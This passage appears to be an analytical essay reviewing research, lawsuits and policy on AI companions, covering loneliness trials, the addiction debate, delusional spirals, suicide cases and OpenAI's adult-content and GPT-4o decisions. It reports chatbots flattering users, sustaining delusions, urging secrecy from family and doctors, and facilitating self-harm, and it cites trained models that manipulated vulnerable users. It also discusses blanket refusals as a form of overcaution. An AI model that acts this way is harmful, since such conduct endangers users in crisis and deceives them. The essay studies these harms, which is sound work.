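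The effects were small, and other explanations are possible. Participants knew that they were giving up AI and may have made an effort to see people. More people also dropped out of the one-day group (26%, compared with 14%), which could distort the comparison, though the result held up when the researchers adjusted for this. Giving up AI also helped heavy and light users about equally. If more use simply meant more harm, heavy users should have benefited more. People who had been using ChatGPT for more months or years did benefit more.

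This trial doesn't contradict the work by De Freitas and colleagues. A conversation can make someone feel less lonely tonight while making them slightly less likely to call a friend tomorrow. De Freitas and colleagues also compared using a chatbot with watching a video or spending an evening alone, while this trial compared life with chatbots to life without them.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the longest study here, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to use them more for companionship and confide in them more by the second survey. People who were still heavily involved reported lower well-being, mainly because they spent less time with others in person.

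But heavy use at the start predicted lower well-being a year later only indirectly, through people's later use. Zhang and colleagues measured that later use in the same survey as well-being and time spent with others, so people who had become unhappy or isolated during the year may have turned to chatbots as a result. More than 60% of the original participants did not return, and they may have fared differently. The study is consistent with the idea that companions can displace human contact, but the experiment by Zhao and colleagues is better evidence of cause, even though it concerned a different kind of use.

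### The dispute over "addiction"

Researchers disagree about whether to call any of this addiction, partly because they measure different things. Fang and colleagues measure emotional dependence (distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it) separately from problematic use (excessive, compulsive use with bad consequences). Other researchers look for six signs of behavioral addiction that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed. These are salience (the activity dominates a person's thoughts), mood modification (they use it to change how they feel), tolerance (they need more of it), withdrawal, conflict with the rest of life, and relapse after attempts to stop.

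*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) looked for these signs on Reddit. It extracted 8,207 descriptions of interactions with AI companions from 248,830 posts in seven communities and sorted them into ten companion roles, such as soulmate, romantic partner, philosopher and coach. People who treated the AI as a romantic partner often described using it to improve their mood (38%) and being strongly attached to it (15%). Disruption to daily life or relationships was more common with coaches (25%) and guardians (19%), although people also credited these roles with practical benefits.

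This matches a pattern in the trial by Fang and colleagues, where heavy users assigned non-personal topics became more emotionally dependent than those who chose their own. Someone who asks a chatbot to approve every decision may depend on it more than someone who flirts with it. But Agarwal and colleagues inferred the signs from what people chose to post, and people may be more likely to write about a chatbot coach when it has disrupted their lives. The percentages can't show how common addiction is among users, or that a chatbot's role causes it.

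The choice of signs also matters. Agarwal and colleagues replaced "tolerance" with "attachment to chatbot", which they describe as reflecting escalating use. But people can be attached to a companion without using it more and more, just as they can be attached to a friend they call every Sunday. Mood modification is just as ambiguous because people also phone friends to feel better, so these two signs alone would classify most close friendships as addictions.

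Neither the World Health Organization's classification of diseases nor the American Psychiatric Association's manual has a separate diagnosis for chatbot use. Both include gambling disorder. The WHO also includes gaming disorder, while the American manual lists internet gaming disorder as a condition that needs more research. The WHO's criteria for gaming disorder are loss of control, gaming that takes priority over other activities, and continued gaming despite harm, normally over at least a year. Affection for a game character is not a criterion. A four-week trial would therefore be too short to establish a comparable disorder of chatbot use, even if it measured the right symptoms.

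Kirk and colleagues are also cautious about the comparison with drugs, because larger doses strengthen dependence in most addictions, whereas people resisted the warmest chatbot. The researchers found no benefit from a month of use but little sign of direct harm. They suggest that the main risk for most people may be that chatbots displace healthier activities, though more vulnerable people may be at greater risk.

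Calling ordinary attachment an illness can itself do harm. The woman whose companion helped her keep taking her medication would show mood modification and attachment, and she might well be distressed if the app shut down. A doctor who treated this as addiction might take away something that helps her and overlook why she needed it. The label can also shift attention from a product's design to a supposed weakness in the user. But avoiding the word "addiction" altogether would be unfair to people who have repeatedly tried to stop, such as the Reddit user who kept deleting and reinstalling the app.

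## When chatbots support binges, delusions and plans for self-harm

A month of chatbot use changed most people in the trials only slightly, but average results can obscure rare, severe harm. Some people have lost touch with reality or died by suicide after weeks or months of conversation with a chatbot. Often the user introduced the dangerous idea, and the chatbot kept agreeing as the idea developed.

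### The validation loop

Suppose the gambler's chatbot gives the cheering reply every night for a month. The conversation could develop like this:

1. The gambler admits to an urge to win back the night's losses.
2. The chatbot praises the plan.
3. The gambler, relieved not to be judged, reveals more, such as a loan that nobody else knows about.
4. The chatbot writes its next reply to fit the whole conversation, which now includes the loan and several of its own messages in favor of betting.
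5. The gambler stops confiding in a partner who would object, so nobody else can challenge the plan.
6. After hundreds of messages, the chatbot no longer gives a warning that it would have given on the first night.

The fourth step happens because language models learn to continue text plausibly, so a model that has given ten encouraging replies will tend to give an eleventh. If the early replies were frank, later ones would tend to be frank too, which could help the gambler.

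### Delusions in real chat logs

The best evidence for the loop comes from people with delusions, because some of them have shared their chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studied 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Some believed they had discovered new physics, and others believed their chatbot had become conscious. Most of the chats where the model could be identified were with GPT-4o.

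The researchers had an AI model label every message, and its labels agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (the paper also gives a figure of 80%). In 37.5%, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had great significance, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. After a romantic message from either side, conversations continued for more than twice as long as after other messages. This doesn't prove that romance prolonged them, since people may be more likely to write such messages when they already plan to talk for a long time.

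Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, used almost the same logs to test whether influence ran both ways. In their model, a message that endorses a delusion raises the log-odds that a later message will do so too. The size of this effect t turns later is

β × e^(−λt)

where β is the initial strength and λ determines how quickly it fades. An effect of 1.25 multiplies the odds by about 3.5.

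| Influence | Initial strength (β) | Turns until it halves |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.25 | 0.81 |
| Chatbot on its own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 |
| User on their own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 |

Users strongly influenced the chatbot, but the effect faded almost at once. The chatbot's influence on its own later messages lasted much longer, and about a quarter of it remained after five turns. In these logs, users tended to cause the sudden increases in delusional talk and chatbots tended to keep it going, as in the fourth step of the loop.

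A version of the model in which chatbots had no influence on users fitted the data much worse, but Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't prove causation. People have long worked radio and television into their delusions, and these users might have become deluded anyway. For example, if someone is entering a manic episode, the chatbot may echo its first signs shortly before the user gets worse. The chatbot's messages would then predict the decline without causing it.

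*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) argues from a mathematical model that sycophancy can mislead even someone who updates their beliefs perfectly. As a simplified example, suppose a user gives their new theory a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9. The chatbot then offers five pieces of supporting evidence, and the user considers each one twice as likely if the theory is right as if it is wrong. The odds rise to 32 to 9, or 78%. The user's arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have found or invented support for a false theory too, so its evidence should not have changed the odds.

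### Suicidal planning

Moore and colleagues found 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbots acknowledged the user's feelings in 66.2% of these cases, and discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4%. In 9.9%, they encouraged or facilitated self-harm. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases, according to the paper's main figures. One passage gives 17%, which may be a mix-up with the share of cases in which the chatbots discouraged violence.

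The best-known individual case is Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who died by suicide on April 11, 2025. He had signed up for ChatGPT in 2024 for help with schoolwork and later told it about suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line but also discouraged him from telling his family, and that its last messages included instructions for a method. His parents sued OpenAI that August. According to Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, they count 213 mentions of suicide by Adam and 1,275 by ChatGPT in their complaint, and allege that OpenAI's software flagged 377 messages for self-harm.

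OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It told the court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described suicidal thoughts dating from several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that his "misuse" of ChatGPT contributed to any harm, as Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* reports. The case was still in litigation in August 2026, when CBS News' *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death* described the parents' campaign for new laws.

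Both sides' numbers could be accurate. The 1,275 mentions presumably include messages urging Adam to get help, so that count doesn't measure encouragement. But a hundred referrals to a crisis line don't make up for one reply that helps someone carry out a plan. After the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which is the sixth step of the loop. OpenAI released the most notorious GPT-4o update two weeks after Adam died, so that update can't explain his death, but the sycophantic version from late March was already in use.

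A more recent lawsuit raises doubts about whether later safeguards solved the problem. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he had no history of mental illness, that ChatGPT reinforced dark ideas about life and death over three months, and that OpenAI alerted nobody when he asked about ending his life, 23 days before he died. These claims remain unproven. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from its consumer app in February, so he was presumably using a newer model by the time he died.

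### Disordered eating, drugs and gambling

Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI in January 2026. The original complaint alleged that the company's chatbots inappropriately discussed eating disorders, self-harm and illegal drug use, among other things, according to WKMS's *Kentucky AG’s lawsuit says AI company ‘preys’ on youth* (2026), but many details were blacked out. Coleman filed an unredacted version in October. It alleges that in 2025 a chatbot insulted a user who felt bad about their appearance and recommended starving to lose weight, NDTV's *Character.AI Chatbots Called Users "Ugly", Encouraged Them To "Starve"* reports. Another chatbot allegedly encouraged a user who was thinking about self-harm to go further.

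The complaint also cites a user's March 2025 email to the company's help center about an abusive chatbot that had suggested suicide. If genuine, the email shows that the company was warned, but not who read the warning. The published reports don't explain how the other conversations came about. The state alleges that at least some of the users were children, but does not give every user's age.

In January, Character.AI told the Kentucky Lantern that user safety was its highest priority and that it had stopped Americans under 18 from having open-ended chats, according to WKMS. In *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, Oberoi (2026) tried the app and could not reproduce the alleged behavior. This is weak evidence that the company has fixed the problem. If one conversation in a hundred went badly wrong, someone who tried twenty would have an 82% chance of seeing nothing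 unusual.

A case involving prescription medicine shows how the fifth step of the loop might work. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping her seizure medication and urged her not to tell her doctors, who were best placed to stop the plan. She died in February 2026. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*.

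For drug use, the strongest evidence comes from tests with simulated users. *K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) tested 33 models in conversations of up to 20 turns on suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and substance misuse. GPT-5.5 scored highest on substance misuse, with 97.6 out of 100. Models almost always avoided poor clinical judgment (average score 99.8), but were less consistent at asking questions to find out how much danger someone was in (average score 79.9).

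The evidence is weakest for gambling. The clearest example of a chatbot supporting it is still the simulated pharmacist in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, and those experiments can't show how often commercial products do the same.

### How many people are affected

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. Neither count gives a rate. Many people in crisis never contact a journalist or a support group, and those who do have usually decided beforehand that a chatbot was involved.

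OpenAI has estimated how often ChatGPT users show signs of distress. The table combines the weekly percentages from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) with the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
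| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These groups overlap, so adding them up would count some people more than once. They also include false alarms. If a detector wrongly flagged just one user in 2,000, that would be about 400,000 people. The detector would also miss people who never put their distress into words. These figures show how many people may need a good reply, but not how many received a bad one or became ill because of ChatGPT.

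### How far newer models have improved

In the same report, OpenAI compared the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with an October update. On difficult test conversations, the share of replies that met OpenAI's own standards rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis, mania and similar problems, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. Clinicians who compared the updated model with GPT-4o judged that it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable replies. The clinicians agreed only 71% to 77% of the time, so some of the remaining failures may be matters of opinion.

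Outside researchers have also found large improvements. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) took 589 excerpts from real harmful conversations and had newer models write the next reply to each. GPT-4o showed delusional behavior, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be conscious, in 50.3% of its replies, compared with 15.6% for GPT-5.4. The share of replies that facilitated harm fell from 6.7% to less than 1%. Other companies' models did not all improve as much. Grok 4.20 facilitated harm in 11.6% of its replies, about the same rate as in the original conversations.

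Chatbots still respond less safely in long conversations. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages to the excerpts, the share of replies to suicidal users that failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) also found that a safe first reply doesn't reliably predict how a model will behave later. A company that tests only opening messages would therefore miss much of the danger.

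Models may also miss distress that users mention in passing. For *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) wrote an everyday conversation in which someone asks for help with things like cooking and replying to a friend. They added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and loss of appetite, putting either all five in the last message or one in every five messages. Two mental health support workers decided how strongly a chatbot should respond to each version. The table shows how often six models met that standard.

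| Model | All five signs together | Signs spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The 3% for GPT-5.5 is low partly because the standard was demanding. When the signs were spread out, the model suggested some kind of support in 71% of conversations, but the support workers usually wanted it to firmly instruct the user to seek help, or to set the task aside itself. Some users would find that intrusive. An earlier Claude model graded the replies and might have favored Anthropic's models, although its grades closely matched those of a human who checked 80 of them. Peart and colleagues tested the models without the instructions and safety software that companies add to their apps, so the finished products may do better.

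GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score in the tests by Vowels and colleagues, but it nearly always fell short here, probably because a problem is harder to recognize in a question about what to cook with pasta and an egg than in a simulated patient's account of it. Requests for practical help with a harmful plan, like the gambler's, may fall somewhere in between.

In obvious crises, current models rarely write anything harmful, but they often leave out useful help. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout et al., 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm, including some about eating disorders. The typical model met 94.5% of clinicians' criteria for avoiding harmful content, but only 46.0% of those for calming the situation. Even when models fully recognized the crisis, they missed at least one recommended step for getting the person help in 35.3% of conversations. All but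 5.5% of these conversations still gave the user some route to human help.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that MIT researchers found GPT-5 much better than its predecessor at handling simulated mental health crises, but that it still struggled when users said they felt addicted to chatbots.

### People whom chatbots help

Many people turn to a chatbot because they have nobody else to talk to, or because they face a long wait for treatment. In a survey of 2,000 British adults for the charity Mental Health UK, which Peart and colleagues cite, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or well-being. Of these users, 66% found it beneficial and 20% said it had helped them avoid a potential crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide, and 9% said a chatbot had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

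In this sample, that means roughly 150 people credited a chatbot with helping them avoid a crisis and 67 blamed one for triggering such thoughts. Subtracting one number from the other wouldn't give the net effect, because people can't know what would have happened without the chatbot and some may belong to both groups. Moore, Anthis and colleagues cite stronger evidence from a randomized trial in which a therapy chatbot reduced symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders compared with staying on a waiting list. The trial didn't test a general assistant, but it makes it harder to argue that every chatbot should stop talking when someone mentions a mental health problem.

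### Whether the chatbot caused the crisis

Many of ChatGPT's 800 million users would have had a crisis even if ChatGPT didn't exist. Worldwide, about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 72,000 ChatGPT users would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, and some of them would have talked to it beforehand. This estimate is rough because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age and other ways.

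A high background rate doesn't show that ChatGPT is harmless. If it raised or lowered the risk by 1%, it would cause or prevent about 720 deaths a year, but neither effect would be visible in a list of 50 cases. Chat logs provide better evidence about individual cases, particularly if the chatbot supplied a step that the person didn't already have or talked them out of getting help.

Researchers can't ethically assign people in crisis to a chatbot that encourages their delusions or plans for self-harm, but companies already assign users at random when they A/B test new versions. Suppose OpenAI tested two versions on a million users each, and about 1,500 users of the first version (0.15%) showed signs of suicidal planning in a week. If the second version raised that number by 10%, the extra 150 people would probably be enough to distinguish the effect from chance. The company would still have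 to check whether more people were suicidal or just more willing to confide in a warmer chatbot.

### Incentive or error

A chatbot's harmful reply may not result from the company's pursuit of engagement. In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, tested how its technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. That model had learned to continue text from the internet, without training on users' ratings. In 2023, an American eating disorder charity, which had no advertising to sell, withdrew its chatbot, Tessa, after it gave users dieting advice.

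The insults in the Kentucky complaint are also hard to explain as a way to win a user's loyalty. The chatbot may have been imitating a cruel character. Flattery and promises of a unique bond fit an engagement incentive better, but the research on sycophancy shows that they can also arise without one.

Raine's parents argue that their son's death was "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. An investigator could test a claim like this by checking how each of the company's training signals scored a harmful reply and a frank alternative. If only the signals based on use or approval favored the harmful reply, and such replies became rare when the company retrained the model without those signals, they would be the likely cause. Records showing that the company chose a version because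 users returned to it more often, despite knowing that it handled crises worse, would be stronger evidence of a deliberate trade-off.

What OpenAI knew in early 2025 is disputed. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its investigators were looking for fraud and foreign influence operations and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The Raine complaint alleges that OpenAI's software flagged hundreds of Adam's messages. Both could be true if the software scored messages but nobody looked at the scores. That would suggest neglect more than a decision to accept deaths in return for growth. But Krueger, who has since left OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

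A harmful reply can also result from a rule that a company chose for other reasons. Peart and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.5 may have overlooked scattered signs of distress because OpenAI's guidelines barred its models from ever overriding users' requests, while Anthropic's also required Claude to protect users' interests. Their data can't confirm this, but if they are right, some of these failures come from a rule that OpenAI could defend as respect for users' choices.

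## The argument that adults should be left to choose

A company that won't override its users' requests can appeal to a long tradition in philosophy. The best-known text is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), and many people who dislike cautious chatbots share Mill's view without having a product to sell. In full, the defence from adult choice runs:

1. Adults usually know better than anyone else what is good for them.
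2. When adults risk harming only themselves, other people have no right to stop them.
3. Refusing adults' requests for their own good, or steering them toward something better, treats them as children.
4. Most people who use chatbots come to no harm.
5. So a company does no wrong by giving adults what they ask for.

### Mill and Feinberg on harm to oneself

Mill accepted that people can be wrong about their own good, but in chapter IV of *On Liberty* he argues that even the most ordinary person knows their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere will probably do it wrongly and in the wrong place. A chatbot company has this problem with a huge number of users. A rule against emotional closeness that it writes for its most isolated users also applies to the woman whose AI companion helps her keep taking her medication.

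Chapter I of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* sets out the liberty principle, that society may force adults to act against their will only to prevent harm to others. Mill writes that a person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for forcing them. Other people may reason or plead with someone who is about to make a mistake, but may not compel or punish them. The principle doesn't cover children, so a company that relies on it has to know which of its users are adults.

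One objection is that few choices affect only the person who makes them. A gambler who loses the rent harms everyone in the household. Mill replies that society may act against someone for breaking a duty to others, but not for the habit that led to it. In his view, parents who spend their children's food money on luxuries deserve blame for neglecting the children, and would deserve just as much if they had invested it sensibly.

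Feinberg's *Harm to Self* (1986) defends the same freedom on different grounds. Mill appeals to the overall benefits of liberty, so strong evidence that some kind of interference made people better off could weaken his case. Feinberg compares a person to a sovereign state, which has a right to govern itself whether or not it does so wisely. On his view, evidence that chatbots make adults slightly lonelier would not justify keeping adults away from them, though evidence that people weren't using them voluntarily might.

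Interference can also insult people, even when it works. A novelist who can't get help with a violent scene, or someone who mentions a bad day and gets a helpline number, may reasonably feel that the company has judged them unfit to run their own lives.

Whether most users come to no harm is a factual question. In August 2025, Sam Altman wrote that most users can tell reality from fiction or role-play "but a small percentage cannot", PC Gamer reported. OpenAI's estimates from that October are consistent with this. They imply that in a given week at least 99.6% of users showed none of the signs of distress it looked for, even if no user showed more than one. But none of those signs measures compulsive use, which people may never mention to the chatbot.

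Mill also gives a reason to extend the user's freedom to the company. In chapter IV, he attacks the bans on alcohol that many American states had passed. Supporters said the bans restricted only the trade, but Mill answers that the state might as well forbid people to drink wine as make it impossible for them to buy any. By the same reasoning, a ban on selling erotic chatbots restricts the adults who want one, although Mill was less sure that sellers who profit from encouraging a vice should be free to operate.

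### The dispute over Replika

In 2020, before ChatGPT existed, OpenAI's employees debated in memos and on Slack whether the companion chatbot Replika should keep using the company's models. Use of Replika boomed during the pandemic, and Artem Rodichev, then its head of AI, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their companions and that sexually charged exchanges were common. Gretchen Krueger and some others at OpenAI thought that letting Replika use the models was too risky, while their opponents argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. The two companies eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

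The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Krueger knew from her own tests how badly the model could respond to suicidal thoughts, while users who relied on it when they were depressed presumably did not. A person can believe that adults should be free to take risks with their own lives and still object when a company leaves them unaware of those risks.

### "Treat adult users like adults"

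OpenAI later moved toward the other side of that argument. *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in February 2025 the company relaxed its guidelines on sexual and violent content, which it called a move away from "AI paternalism". On October 14, Altman announced a larger change in a post that Romero (2025) reproduces in *OpenAI Plans to Add Erotica to ChatGPT*. He wrote that OpenAI had restricted ChatGPT out of concern for mental health, making it less useful and enjoyable for many people without mental health problems, but that it could now safely relax most of the restrictions. He said that from December OpenAI would allow erotica for age-verified adults, under its principle to "treat adult users like adults".

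Altman replied to critics that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the new policy to film ratings (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He made exceptions for content that harms others and for users in a mental health crisis, whom OpenAI would treat "very different from users who are not", according to Futurism. This position is close to Mill's principle, with a soft paternalist's exception for users in crisis.

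Altman also promised that OpenAI would try to help users achieve their long-term goals "without being paternalistic". This goes further than leaving adults to choose, since a company that only supplied what people asked for would not need to consider their goals. A frank reply to the gambler would fit this promise better than an encouraging one.

### The erotic mode

OpenAI never released the erotic mode. It missed the December date, and the company then planned a launch in the first quarter of 2026.

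Hours before Altman's announcement, OpenAI had introduced a council of eight outside experts on well-being. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says that they would advise the company and help define healthy interactions with AI. When OpenAI briefed them on the erotic mode in January, they unanimously opposed it, according to *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, The Decoder's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. They warned that it could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways to access it. One member, citing users who had killed themselves after becoming attached to ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had already told them that it would go ahead. Some employees also worried about compulsive use, a drift toward more extreme content, and the loss of real relationships.

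OpenAI also had difficulty checking ages. Its software estimated people's ages from their behavior, and at one point it mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* put the number of people under 18 using ChatGPT each week at about 100 million, so that error rate would have let in about 12 million of them. OpenAI told the Journal that its software performed to industry standards and that no such system would be foolproof.

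In early March, OpenAI postponed the launch again, and later that month it shelved the mode indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that two more problems had emerged by then. Models trained on sexual material also produced illegal scenarios that were hard to filter out, and some investors asked why OpenAI would risk its reputation for a "relatively small upside". The Star's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that the company said it wanted to do long-term research on explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. In September, ChatGPT still restricted erotic requests and the mode had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

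Most of these reasons don't count against the argument that adults should be left to choose. Mill excluded children from his principle, and an adult's freedom to read erotica doesn't require a company to offer it at a loss. Only the warnings about dependence and compulsive use concern what adults may do to themselves, and the published accounts don't show how much those warnings influenced the decision.

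AI romance may be riskier than erotica. After Altman's announcement, Amanda Askell, a philosopher who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, wrote that AI romance worried her more because it seemed likely to make users vulnerable to the company providing it in many ways. 404 Media's *OpenAI Catches Up to AI Market Reality* quotes her post.

### The protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o showed how much users could lose through a company's decision. The company first removed the model in August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, but restored it for paying users within days because so many people complained. On January 29, 2026, it announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for good, and did so on February 13.

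OpenAI pointed out that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts this at about 100,000 people, assuming 100 million daily users. The true number was probably higher, since Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported hundreds of millions of daily users in 2025. The percentage also understates demand, because people on the free plan couldn't choose the model.

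When Altman appeared on a live podcast a week before the retirement, thousands of messages about GPT-4o filled the chat. Some users tried to build their own copies through OpenAI's service for developers. One wrote that any model could say "I love you", but that only GPT-4o had made them feel it.

For a broader picture, Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written between August 2025 and March 2026. Posting peaked around the February retirement. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping the model or opposing the changes to it, and an AI model sorted these into categories:

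| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 36.7% |
| Conversational style or quality of replies | 30.6% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29.2% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28.2% |
| Wider social or ethical concerns | 25.2% |
| Personalized help and a shared history of working together | 11.4% |

Some posts gave two reasons. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, so they show what committed protesters cared about, not what most users of GPT-4o felt.

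*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes posts from the earlier removal of GPT-4o in August. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another, who had named the chatbot Hugh, wished for a chance to say goodbye. Several argued that the choice should be theirs. One wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to", and another compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away a child's plate and claims to know what the child wants.

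The psychologist Stephanie Johnson told Quiroz-Gutierrez that socially isolated or neurodivergent people might benefit from practicing social skills with a friendly chatbot, and that losing it could feel like losing a friend. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) is less sympathetic. It suggests that research on attachment supports seeing the protests as grief rather than a rational assessment of what the new models could do. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead users to oppose its retirement. But people can grieve and still have good judgment, since they also grieve for friends who really did help them. In more than a quarter of the posts that gave a reason, people argued that nothing else did the same job.

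Still, the protesters were asking for more than Mill's principle supports. It protects adults from coercion, and a company that stops offering a product coerces nobody. A better argument would be that people had paid for the model and built their work or routines around it, so OpenAI owed them more than two weeks' notice. Lai proposes archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new model.

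### Where the defence succeeds

The defence is convincing against lectures like the one the gambler might have received. Mill allows people to warn and persuade each other, but that lecture would have done little of either. The defence is also a strong argument against blanket refusals. A chatbot that ends the conversation whenever someone mentions suicide or drugs may abandon a person who wanted to talk, or who needed to know which drugs are dangerous to combine.

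A company also shouldn't treat every lonely user as ill. The psychiatrist Andrew Gerber told Quiroz-Gutierrez that attachment to chatbots didn't surprise him much, because people also grow attached to dogs, cars and houses. Wu recounts that in September 2025, Nick Turley confirmed that ChatGPT might switch models when a conversation turned to sensitive or emotional topics, even if the user had picked GPT-4o. Protesters complained to Nolan that this happened "without consent or notification". Soft paternalism can justify such a switch when someone shows signs of a crisis, but not whenever a widow talks about her husband. A company that believes the switch is right should be willing to tell her about it.

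### Permitting and optimizing

Altman's October 14 post also limits the defence. He wrote that ChatGPT should act like a friend "only if you want it, not because we are usage-maxxing". Usage-maxxing is slang for pushing use as high as possible, or engagement optimization. The limit therefore has two conditions: the user must want the friendly behavior, and the company must not have chosen it to increase use.

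A company can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, two companies might each offer a "friendly" setting that is off by default. Northwind writes a description of a friendly style and checks that its chatbot follows it. Southgate tests twenty friendly styles and keeps the one that brings the most people back the next day. Both companies' customers asked for a friendly chatbot and got one, but Southgate's customers didn't choose among the twenty styles and don't know how the company chose. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, users' attachment peaked at a moderately warm setting, but users who click "friendly" haven't asked for the setting that will attach them most.

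Northwind permits a kind of conversation, while Southgate tunes its product to increase it. A company that permits erotica would have its AI write a scene when a verified adult asks for one. A company that optimizes for engagement might have its AI steer a chat about cooking toward sex, or break off a scene just before the end, because tests had shown that people then stayed longer.

The defence's premises give Southgate much less support. Mill trusts people's own judgment because outsiders know less about their lives. But a company that has stored someone's conversations and tested replies on millions of others may know better than that person what will keep them up until three in the morning. The complaint about steering also applies to Southgate. It steers people toward more use without even claiming to do so for their good, so asking it to stop doesn't treat its customers as children.

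Even the claim that most users are unharmed is less reassuring when a system can single out the vulnerable ones. A bar that serves whisky to anyone who orders it will have some customers with a drinking problem, but if it learns which regulars are trying to quit and offers them a free glass as they leave, it will make their problems worse while most customers remain unharmed. The chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained did something similar when they encouraged harmful urges only in the few users who rewarded it.

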